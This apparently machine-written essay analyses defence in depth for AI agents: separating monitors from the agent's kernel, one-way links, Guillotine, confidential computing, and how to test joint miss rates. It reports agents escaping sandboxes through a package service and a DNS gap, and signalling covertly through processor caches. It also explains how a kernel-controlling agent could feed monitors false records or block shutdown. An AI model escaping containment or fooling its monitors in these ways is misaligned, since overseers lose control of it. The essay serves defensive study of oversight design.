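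The small benefit from changing suppliers is a reason to try a different kind of check before buying another judge. Difficulty could be the main cause of shared misses, or all suppliers could be training their models in similar ways, and a different kind of check could help in either case. But the new check also has to catch enough harmful actions. The rule layer missed 53% of them in Yang's examples from cloud services, which its standard rules did not cover. Even if its misses were independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of what the judge had missed.

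## Separating the layers and what it costs

A different kind of check helps the example company only if the fault that defeats one check leaves the other working. Preckshot's 1994 NRC report, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), requires engineers to assume that diverse systems will fail together unless those systems are also independent. So the company needs to separate its layers as well as vary them.

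### Seven kinds of separation

The table lists the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the layers no longer share | Shared cause this removes | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A crash or memory error inside one layer's program | The kernel and everything beneath it |
| Kernel | A crash or takeover of the agent's kernel | The hypervisor, the processor and the power supply |
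| Machine | An escape through the hypervisor, leaks through the processor, one workload using up all the memory | The network, the controller, the credentials, and flaws in software that both machines run |
| Network path | A crash or takeover of the proxy | The controller and the credentials |
| Credentials | The theft of one password or token | The system that issues credentials, and the people who run it |
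| Supplier | A flaw or faulty update in one supplier's product | Parts that both suppliers use, and the staff who configure both products |
| Team with authority to stop the work | One group's mistaken decision to let the agent continue | False information that reaches both teams, and senior managers over both |

Stronger kinds of separation do not include the weaker ones. Monitors from two suppliers still stop together if they run on the same kernel and it crashes, so a company usually needs several kinds of separation at once.

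The example company already runs its checker, proxy and monitor as separate processes. Preckshot considers this hard to defend as independence, because it relies on the operating system to keep the programs apart. Separate machines are better, but they can still interfere with each other over a network. One may send data the other cannot handle, or stop sending data the other is waiting for. A shared credential can also undo the separation, as it did in Azurescape.

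Changing suppliers may separate the layers less than it appears to. Preckshot warns that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer and sell it under their own labels. AI judges from different suppliers also overlapped heavily in the 2026 measurements.

Preckshot ranks using a different company as the strongest form of diversity between teams, followed by a different management team and then different engineers. Management matters most because it controls resources and sets the culture. Even if stopping an agent is a separate job, the decision is less independent when the person who makes it reports to the manager whose project would be late.

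The company can use its fault tree to see what separation would gain. Suppose it moves the monitor to another machine with its own network path and credentials, and stops using the controller to configure it. A kernel takeover (K) or a harmful change by the controller (S) now lets data leave unnoticed only if the monitor also stays silent (M):

T = K·M + S·M + C·L·F·M

With the earlier figures of 1% for shared failures and 10% for each layer's misses, the joint miss rate falls from 1.01% to about 0.11%. Adding a fifth layer on the old server would reduce it far less. Data would still leave in about 1.1% of attempts, but the company would learn of 90% of those cases.

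This calculation assumes that the monitor works as well after a kernel takeover as before. If the monitor still relies on the kernel's record, the agent can falsify that record, and K·M becomes almost as likely as K.

### Out-of-band monitoring

An *out-of-band monitor* runs on systems the agent cannot control and gets its evidence through them. For the example company, the network switch could report how much data leaves the server and where it goes. The outside firm that runs the agent's model could supply a record of requests and replies.

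The monitor can compare the switch's records with the kernel's. If the kernel reports no connections while the switch counts two gigabytes leaving, something is wrong, even if the monitor cannot tell what. Preckshot calls the use of different measurements *signal diversity*, and ranks it highest when the sensors measure different quantities by different physical effects. But the switch cannot read encrypted traffic, so it might miss a small amount of stolen data sent to an approved address.

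The evidence should travel to the monitor over a one-way path. A one-way hardware link, often called a data diode, may have a light transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other, and no way to send a signal back. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital control systems, mentions one-way hardware as an acceptable way to prevent unauthorised access.

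In a reactor, the protected system normally sends data out through such a link, so nothing harmful can come in. The company's monitor instead receives data through the link, so it is less protected. The agent could not read the monitor's data, delete its records or learn whether an attack on it had worked, but it could still send harmful input. Preckshot's criteria therefore call for checking the format and value of all incoming data before use. That is difficult for a monitor built on a language model, because text in the expected format can still contain instructions meant to mislead it.

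A one-way link also can't confirm that a record has arrived. The switch can number its records so that the monitor can detect a gap, and the monitor should raise an alarm after a gap or a long silence. The NRC guidance gives a similar example, a *watchdog timer* that puts equipment in a safe state without relying on the main system's software. Preckshot cautions that engineers have found watchdogs hard to build reliably.

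Finally, the monitor needs a shutdown method that the agent cannot block. At present it sends the controller an order to stop the container, and the controller passes the order to software on the agent's server. An agent that controls the kernel can ignore that order, so the monitor needs to be able to cut the server's network connection at the switch or its electricity at an external power unit. Using the server's built-in remote management processor would be less safe, because programs on the server can often communicate with it.

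### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose building this separation into the computer that runs a dangerous model. On an ordinary processor, a hypervisor and the virtual machines it controls use the same cores and leave traces in the same caches. Guillotine would have separate "model cores" and "hypervisor cores", each type with its own memory. The model cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor cores could pause the model cores, read their memory or switch them off.

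To use a network or other device, the model would write a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor would examine the request, carry it out if it seemed reasonable, and return the result. This hypervisor could be simpler than an ordinary one because it would not have to share its cores with the model or imitate devices. Mickens and colleagues want developers to *formally verify* it, which means proving mathematically that its code meets its specification.

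A separate control console would set one of six isolation levels. The first four range from normal operation, through restricted and blocked communication, to switching everything off and disconnecting the cables. At the two highest levels, the system would damage its cables or destroy the equipment, for example by flooding the data centre. The console and the hypervisor cores would exchange regular signals, and if either stopped receiving them, the system would go offline. The hypervisor could raise the isolation level by itself but never lower it.

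Seven administrators would supervise the console, with five votes needed to relax the isolation and three to tighten it. If a model had an independent 10% chance of deceiving each administrator, it would deceive at least five about once in 5,700 attempts. But if all seven relied on the same false report, the chance could be as high as 10%. The low threshold for tightening is also risky because three mistaken administrators could order the destruction of a data centre.

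The design depends on special processors, a verified hypervisor and laws that force developers to use it. It also depends on a detector that recognises misbehaviour, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a "black box" and include in the trusted computing base. If the detector misses an attack and no administrator notices, the system stays at its normal level and never moves to the stronger ones. A model could also do harm through a connection that the hypervisor allows, much as OpenAI's agents did through the package service.

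Mickens and colleagues present no prototype or measurements, so their Guillotine proposal is better evidence of how far separation could go than of how well it would work. They acknowledge that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and they suggest that governments encourage its use by reducing the legal liability of companies that adopt it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had to act faster and use equipment it already had. On 20 July 2026, the day it made the connection between its tests and the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required every job in its research container service to run in a microVM. At first, it denied all outbound network access. It also blocked the containers from using the package service, then removed the service from that environment.

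In the earlier fault tree for the incident, an agent reached the internet if the package service relayed its requests (R), or if the agent took over its virtual machine (V) and the outbound controls failed (N). Removing the service eliminates R. OpenAI is also adding two separate sets of network controls for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. If these fail as N1 and N2, the tree becomes:

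T = V·N1·N2

An agent would then have to succeed three times instead of once. OpenAI says it has designed the controls so that a compromised job or service cannot change its own network limits. Without this restriction, an agent that took over one service might cause both N1 and N2.

OpenAI is also installing more sensors on host machines and planting decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is developing tools to stop tests across the whole company by type of agent or task. It plans an automatic shutdown for when on-call staff do not answer an alert, which would remove a cause of failure that several monitors share.

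The new tree holds only if no remaining service can reach the internet for an agent, but a model soon found one that could. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, notes that the task did not include testing any defences.

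OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that its most advanced models no longer have access to the live internet during training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models practise on stored web pages instead.

OpenAI then set its own agents to attack the new defences. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. Some agents in separate microVMs on the same hardware exchanged messages through the processor's cache, without a network or shared files. Others communicated through shared storage or by competing for processor time. 机器之心 reports that most of these channels were slow and hard to use, and that researchers had usually told the agents which channel to try or how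 to encode a message.

These tests show that agents on one machine still have a usable connection when they run on separate kernels. As with VMScape, even a slow channel is enough to transmit a password. The tests do not show that agents would start communicating this way unprompted.

In July, some security experts called for more complete isolation, saying that tests of the most capable models may need an "air-gapped" environment, with no connection to other networks (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI has combined isolation with more monitoring. By 18 November, it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

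### Confidential computing

Ordinarily, whoever controls the host's kernel can read everything on the machine. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and blocks the host's kernel and hypervisor from reading it. It also supports attestation, which lets another computer check which software the virtual machine started with before sending it any secrets. Intel and AMD sell processors that do this.

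The example company could put its monitor in a confidential virtual machine on the agent's server. An agent that took over the host could not then steal the monitor's credential or rewrite its code. If the monitor also signed each message with a key kept in the virtual machine's protected memory, the agent could no longer forge the monitor's regular signal, which was possible in the earlier design.

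The agent could still stop the monitor, cut its connection or give it false kernel records. A switch on another machine would detect the loss of the monitor's signal, but a monitor given false records would keep reporting no problems. Confidential computing therefore removes the host from the trusted computing base for the monitor's secrets and code, but not for the records it checks. Putting the agent inside the protected machine would be a mistake because it would hide the agent's memory from monitors on the host.

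The processor was already a shared component, and confidential computing makes more of the company's protection depend on it. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on the protected memory of current Intel and AMD server processors. They attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted secrets, including keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected.

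TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so an agent could not carry it out through software alone. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks. The attack changes little for a company that owns its servers and locks the room. It matters more to a company that uses confidential computing because it does not trust the people who run the servers. Software attacks on processors, such as Foreshadow, remain a concern for both companies.

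### CrowdStrike and the Windows kernel

Security software can be the shared cause of failure. CrowdStrike's Falcon looks for attacks on computers, and part of it runs inside the Windows kernel so that it can observe other programs and resist tampering. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that made this part read a 21st input value when the surrounding code supplied only 20. The error crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

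CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had reached about 8.5 million machines by then, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The affected organisations had separate machines, networks and credentials, but their machines ran the same code in the kernel and received the same update at almost the same time.

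If the example company ran such a product on both the agent's server and the monitor's machine, one bad update could crash both. That would be an outage but not an escape, because the agent would stop too. If the update crashed only the monitor's machine, the agent would keep running unwatched unless a missing signal triggered an alarm.

Microsoft has since worked with CrowdStrike and other security companies to move their products out of the kernel. In June 2025, it announced a preview of a Windows platform on which security products can run as ordinary programs, so a crash in one should not bring down the whole machine. Microsoft also began requiring its partner security companies to release updates gradually, so a fault would show up on a few machines first.

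This change protects the kernel from the security product, but an attacker who takes over Windows can still stop the product or give it false information, perhaps more easily than before. A company worried about a hostile agent would still need a monitor on another machine.

### Separation in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much separation is enough without knowing how often digital systems fail together. The NRC considers that traditional methods cannot predict how likely such failures are, but that engineers can work out their effects.

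Preckshot's method first divides a system into *blocks*, the smallest parts whose internal faults will not spread to other equipment. For each type of block, the analyst assumes that all identical blocks fail together and produce the most harmful credible outputs, then checks whether the remaining equipment can keep the plant safe.

The example company could do this without estimating c. Its server would count as one block, because everything on it relies on one kernel. If that block fails in the worst way, all four layers fail. If the monitor ran on its own machine, at least one layer would keep working.

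Preckshot recognises six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. For software, using different algorithms matters most and using a different programming language matters least. This fits the 2026 experiment, in which coding agents often made the same mistakes in different languages.

The NRC guidance allows reliance on diversity within a digital system only if the diverse parts share no power supply, memory, communications module or maintenance tool whose failure could defeat the safety function. The main control room normally also needs displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable. If a minor system connects to a more important one, reviewers assess both by the more important system's standards. By that rule, the example company would have to protect a simple log viewer as carefully as its monitor if the two shared a credential.

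In 2023, the commissioners of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed nuclear plants to omit a diverse automatic backup if an analysis shows that the shared failure poses little risk. The guidance may change again, because a May 2025 executive order requires the NRC to revise all its regulations and guidance.

These rules address hidden design defects, not an opponent searching for them, so an AI company would probably need wider margins. But it has one advantage over a power plant, which is that an agent's server needs nothing more once someone has switched it off, while a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

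### The regress objection

A sceptic might object that anything used to separate the layers is another component they share. Layers in separate virtual machines share a hypervisor, and layers on separate physical machines share a network switch. OpenAI's package service, which became the agents' main way out, is good evidence for this objection.

The objection is correct that layers will always share something, but some shared components are more likely to fail than others. They differ in size, in how much input an agent can send them, and in how thoroughly people can check them.

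| Separator | Size | What the agent can send it | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | A large server program with many functions | Files and many kinds of request | Testing and review |
| Linux kernel, separating containers | Tens of millions of lines of code | Hundreds of types of system call | Testing and review |
| Firecracker and KVM | About 170,000 lines, plus the parts of Linux they use | Requests to a few simulated devices and to KVM | Testing and review of less code |
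| seL4, a very small kernel | About 10,000 lines | A few types of system call | Mathematical proof |
| External power switch | A few electrical parts | Nothing | Testing every position |

Mickens and colleagues cite seL4 as evidence that developers can prove a hypervisor free of common errors such as memory leaks. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly, and it does not cover the other programs a working system needs. But it is much stronger evidence than developers can provide for a kernel the size of Linux.

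Simple devices are even easier to check. The NRC accepts testing alone only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A switch with two on-off inputs has four combinations, while a filter that reads 100-byte messages has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible messages, too many to test.

If the company replaces a shared component that fails in 1% of attempts with one that fails in 0.01%, the layers still share a component, but the floor on their joint miss rate is 100 times lower. The regress can therefore stop at a component that is small, that the agent can barely reach and that engineers can check thoroughly, but the package service met none of these conditions.

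### Cost, delay and complexity

Some layers can be separated with little effort. The example company could, in perhaps a day, replace its one shared credential with three, each limited to what its program needs. Separate kernels also add little computing overhead. In Agache and colleagues' tests, a Firecracker microVM started in about an eighth of a second and needed less than five megabytes of extra memory.

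People cost more, because filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before accounting for holidays and illness. A small company could instead have staff on call and let an automatic system stop the agent if nobody answers.

The largest drawback may be that the agent can do less. OpenAI removed the package service from its research containers and cut off its most advanced models' access to live web pages during training. It also paused some training and testing while it strengthened the defences. A company whose agent must search the web or install current software cannot copy all these measures and keep the agent useful.

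Automatic shutdown causes delays of its own. If a monitor sends a signal every ten seconds and the network loses one in 100,000, a rule that stops the agent at the first missing signal would cause a false alarm about every 12 days. Waiting for three missing signals in a row would prevent most of these, but fewer than expected, because one network fault often loses several signals together. It would also give a real attacker up to half a minute before the agent stops.

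Updates involve a similar choice. Updating the monitor's machine a few days after the agent's server would keep one faulty update from stopping both. But it would leave known flaws open for longer on the monitor's machine, and attackers were exploiting OMIGOD within three days of Microsoft's fix. The company could delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes on both machines quickly, accepting a small risk that a fix is faulty.

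Every separation also adds settings that someone can get wrong, as happened with the open internet connections in Irregular's test environments. A system with four components that one engineer can draw on a page may be safer than a system with ten that nobody fully understands.

For the company's bug-fixing agent, separate credentials, a microVM and a monitor on another machine would probably bring most of the benefit at a modest cost. If the server held only test data, even the monitor's separate machine might be hard to justify. A laboratory that tests hacking skills with its usual safeguards off has much more to lose, so it can more easily justify an offline environment and a separate team with the power to stop the test.

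## What testing can show about independence

Once the example company has separated its layers, it will want evidence that they now fail independently. The obvious test is whether all four layers miss the same action at a rate no higher than the product of their individual miss rates. If each layer misses 10% of actions, that product is 1 in 10,000, and confirming a rate that low takes a lot of testing.

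### How many trials the company needs

Suppose the company runs n harmful actions past the whole stack, and at least one layer stops or flags each of them. If the true joint miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. When that chance has fallen to 5%, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

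The company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a joint miss. If it sees one joint miss, it needs about 47,400. By the same calculation, the 560 harmful actions in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* could at best have supported a claim that the joint miss rate is below about 1 in 190.

Good stacks will often fail this test. If the four layers are independent and their joint miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, 30,000 trials will produce three joint misses on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a stack needs a true joint miss rate of about 1 in 600,000. Passing does not prove independence, because layers that overlap heavily can still pass if each one is good enough. But the company mainly needs a low joint miss rate, whether or not the layers are independent.

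The company could run 30,000 five-minute trials on 100 servers in about a day. Choosing the right trials is harder. If the company tests 30,000 rewordings of one attack, it learns little about any other attack, and if no trial includes an attempt to take over the kernel, it learns nothing about how often such attempts succeed.

The results also apply only to the versions tested. Yang found that in 50 of 112 batches, the provider had used a different version of one judge than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only trace was a field recording which model had answered. Upgrades can also change how much the judges' errors overlap. Ghanem cites research showing that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so upgrading two judges might reduce each one's errors but increase the overlap between them.

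### Butler and Finelli's argument

Some systems need failure rates much lower than 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered systems such as aircraft controls, whose acceptable chance of failure is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, engineers would have to run 10,000 copies for about 114 years to expect a single failure.

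Engineers hoped to avoid such tests by running several programs together, measuring each one's failure rate and multiplying the rates. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million runs. The system fails if at least two are wrong at the same time. If the programs fail independently, the chance of this over an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. The assumption can make the chance of failure look up to a million times smaller than it is.

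To justify assuming that programs fail independently, engineers would have to measure how often two of them fail together. But the system fails whenever two programs do, so this joint failure rate must be no higher than the target failure rate for the whole system. Measuring it takes as long as testing the system directly.

Butler and Finelli show how a long test could mislead engineers. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has about a 92% chance of finding no joint failures. Engineers might then conclude that the programs fail independently, although joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as they would be if that were true.

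Knight and Leveson could disprove independence because their programs failed together often enough for them to count the joint failures. Butler and Finelli write that in very reliable systems "negative results are possible, but never positive results". They apply the same objection to formulas that allow for correlation. Engineers can fit such a formula to programs that fail fairly often, but cannot check whether it still holds for programs that almost never fail.

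Their argument does not rule out a test for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The right target depends on how many harmful attempts the company expects. With a million a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 successes. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

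Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical faults if the equipment has separate housings, separate power supplies and enough shielding. They reject it for design faults. The company's separate machines are a good reason to expect hardware breakdowns to be independent, but not failures caused by flaws in a version of Linux that both machines run.

### How an adversary changes the numbers

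An attacker who learns that four layers depend on the same component, such as a memory chip, has a reason to concentrate on it, but that dependence does not make the component more likely to fail at random.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probabilities apply even to deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know when the next successful one will come. Some security specialists disagree. The paper also notes that intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until someone fixes it. Attackers also control the mix of attacks, so a miss rate averaged over the company's own test may differ from the miss rate against real attacks.

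For example, suppose one unusual kind of file gets past all four layers every time and appears in 1 in 100,000 of the actions from which the company draws its trials. A test of 30,000 trials has about a 74% chance of including no files of this kind. The company could correctly report a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who knew to use such a file would still succeed every time.

Littlewood and Strigini describe how the value of redundancy depends on the attack. Suppose several servers provide a service that any one of them could keep running. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each, attacking ten servers takes ten times the effort of attacking one. If all ten have the same flaw, an attacker who has exploited it on one server can attack the other nine with almost no extra effort. And if control of one server lets the attacker corrupt the rest, each added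 server only gives the attacker another way in. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct", but they do not conclude that redundancy is useless.

They also give an upper limit on the joint miss rate that does not require independence. The company sorts attacks into types and measures each layer's miss rate on each type. For any type, two layers cannot both miss more often than the better one does:

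P ≤ Σ P(type i) × min(qA,i , qB,i)

Suppose half the harmful actions are openly harmful commands and half are scripts that hide what they do. The command checker misses 2% of the commands and 40% of the scripts, while the container limits miss 30% of the commands and 3% of the scripts. Overall, the checker misses 21% of harmful actions and the container limits miss 16.5%. At most 2% of the commands and 3% of the scripts can get past both layers, so together the layers miss at most 2.5% of all harmful actions, however their failures are related within each type.

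The limit also helps against an attacker who chooses the type, because an agent that used only scripts would get past both layers at most 3% of the time. But the company can measure only the types it has thought of, and it has to treat a script that takes over the kernel as a separate type. If the checker approves such scripts, both layers miss them every time, and the limit for that type is 100%.

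### Whether correlated layers are worth having

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum essay by OscarD (2025), argues that an intelligent adversary may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. It gives the example of a state-backed attacker who can exploit undisclosed software flaws, and whom no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop. In such cases, it argues, the defender would do better to spend the money on one very secure layer. A commenter objected that engineers use several barriers because even good ones fail, not to excuse weak ones. OscarD replied that a limited budget forces a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

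But a layer that cannot stop an attack may still delay it, make it require more resources or reveal it, as OscarD also points out. In the earlier example, a harmful action got past all four layers in about 1% of attempts, almost always because of a shared failure. An agent that could keep trying would eventually succeed. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that leads staff to stop the agent, though, the agent has only about a 17% chance of succeeding first. If the chance of an alarm is 20%, the agent's chance falls to about 5%. The layers provide this protection even if the successful attack would disable all of them.

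This works only if the attacker has to make its failed attempts where the company can see them. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the same Linux version may need just one attempt on the company's server. Someone also has to act on the alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the first alert. Correlated layers therefore help most against an agent that has to explore the company's system as it goes, and least against one that arrives with a working exploit.

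### Mapping dependencies and switching components off

The company can learn a lot about its stack without estimating any probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, lists "system safety analysis" among the methods for assessing AI risk, which examines how components depend on one another and on people, and how a failure in one part could endanger the whole system.

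The company would list everything each layer needs, including electricity, software updates, credentials and the staff who answer its alarms. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that safeguards have partly independent observations, models and authority. The company could apply this recommendation by checking whether its layers read the same evidence, use similar AI models to judge it, or rely on the same system or person to act.

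The company should compare this list with what its programs actually do, such as which servers they contact and which credentials they use. A single shared component on the list disproves independence, but an empty list proves much less because someone may have missed a dependency.

To find missed dependencies, the company can build a copy of its system with fake data and run a harmless program that keeps attempting forbidden actions. It then switches off one shared component at a time and records which layers still block the actions, which raise an alarm and how long each takes. Software engineers call planned failures of this kind "chaos engineering". For the original single-server design, the company might expect these results:

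| What the company switches off | Expected result | Hidden problem to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No data can leave, and the checker and the monitor lose their language models | The scaffolding runs commands without waiting for the checker |
| Controller | The layers keep their last settings, but the monitor cannot stop the container | Nobody learns that the order to stop it failed |
| Shared credential | The checker, the proxy and the monitor can no longer log in to the controller | One of them falls back to settings that allow everything |
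| Kernel | The agent and all four layers stop | After a restart, the agent starts before its monitor |

One trial may be enough to reveal each of these problems, because a layer that cannot work without a component will usually fail every time that component is off. Shutdown tests therefore need far fewer trials than estimating a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

Switching a component off simulates a crash but not a takeover, which is more dangerous because the component keeps running. To simulate a takeover, the company should also feed the monitor a false kernel record and have the controller send settings that allow everything, then check whether anything raises an alarm. It should repeat the tests after major updates, since an update can add a dependency. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly recommends rechecking, at each update, the assumptions that earlier safeguards depend on.

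### Testing the assembled stack

The company also needs to attack all the layers together, because separate tests don't reliably show what each layer adds. For each group of three AI judges out of four, Yang counted the harmful actions that got past all three. Across the four groups, adding the rule layer caught 86 of these actions, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. Adding a crude list of 50 text patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, still caught nine. These figures count an action sent to a human reviewer as a miss. If review counts as a catch, the rule layer's advantage shrinks to 31 against 21.

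Fixed examples like Yang's don't test the layers against an attacker who adapts to them, so the company also needs a *red team* to play that attacker. But a red team that finds nothing does not show that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources, and that the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds it gets and what tools the model has.

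The company should give the team its list of shared components. In some exercises, the team should start with control of one of them, such as the kernel, to test whether the monitor on another machine still raises an alarm. Starting this way takes far fewer trials. Suppose the company has good reason to believe that shared failures occur in at most 1% of attempts. To keep undetected shared failures below 1 in 10,000 attempts, the monitor must miss at most 1% of them. About 300 trials without a miss would support that at 95% confidence, instead of 30,000. The smaller number depends on the assumed 1% rate of shared failures, which the company still has to justify in some other way.

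### Safety cases

The company could set out that justification in a *safety case*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For each component that two or more layers need, the company would write down what happens to every layer if the component crashes or the agent takes it over, what protection remains, and the evidence for each answer.

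Suppose the company wants to claim that data leaves unnoticed in less than 0.1% of harmful attempts. The earlier estimate for the improved design, with the monitor on a separate machine, was about 0.11%, which is too high to support the claim. The company would have to improve the monitor or show that shared failures occur in less than about 0.9% of attempts.

None of these figures is precise, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities in a safety case are often useful mainly because they lay out an expert's reasoning for others to question. For instance, a reader could ask why the company expects the monitor to work as well after a kernel takeover as before, and request the results of the exercises that began with a takeover.

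OscarD would rather have one strong, fairly simple argument that a superintelligent AI is safe than many independent but weaker ones, because readers can check every step of the single argument. But even a strong argument may contain an unnoticed mistake. The AI's developer also has an interest in a favourable conclusion, so someone outside the company should check the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no established mechanism exists for validating developers' pre-release decisions to accept a risk.

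### What official reports and laboratories claim

Darapaneni and colleagues write that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* largely fits that description. It defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and states that layering should give much stronger protection than any single method. But its chapters on risk management and technical safeguards contain no measurement of how often the layers fail together. Its example combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Language models may do several of these jobs, and Yang's judges showed how much such checks can overlap.

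The report also compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections although none works perfectly. The comparison supports using several methods but leaves out an adversary who studies what those methods have in common. The report acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. It adds that the safety frameworks AI companies have published typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power. Without such a limit, a company has no target joint miss rate to test against.

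Dung and Mai noted in 2025 that OpenAI listed defence in depth as a core principle of its approach to safety. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI included defence in depth in the plans for its research systems and called for independent controls. But the evidence it has published mostly shows dependence between controls, as when one package service undermined three protections.

Anthropic's May 2026 account of Claude Cowork identifies which isolation mechanisms relied on the virtual machine's inner kernel. This is useful evidence about how the system could fail, and a good reason not to count all the mechanisms as independent. Anthropic could show how much protection the mechanisms that didn't rely on the kernel add by publishing the results of exercises in which the attacker already controls it.
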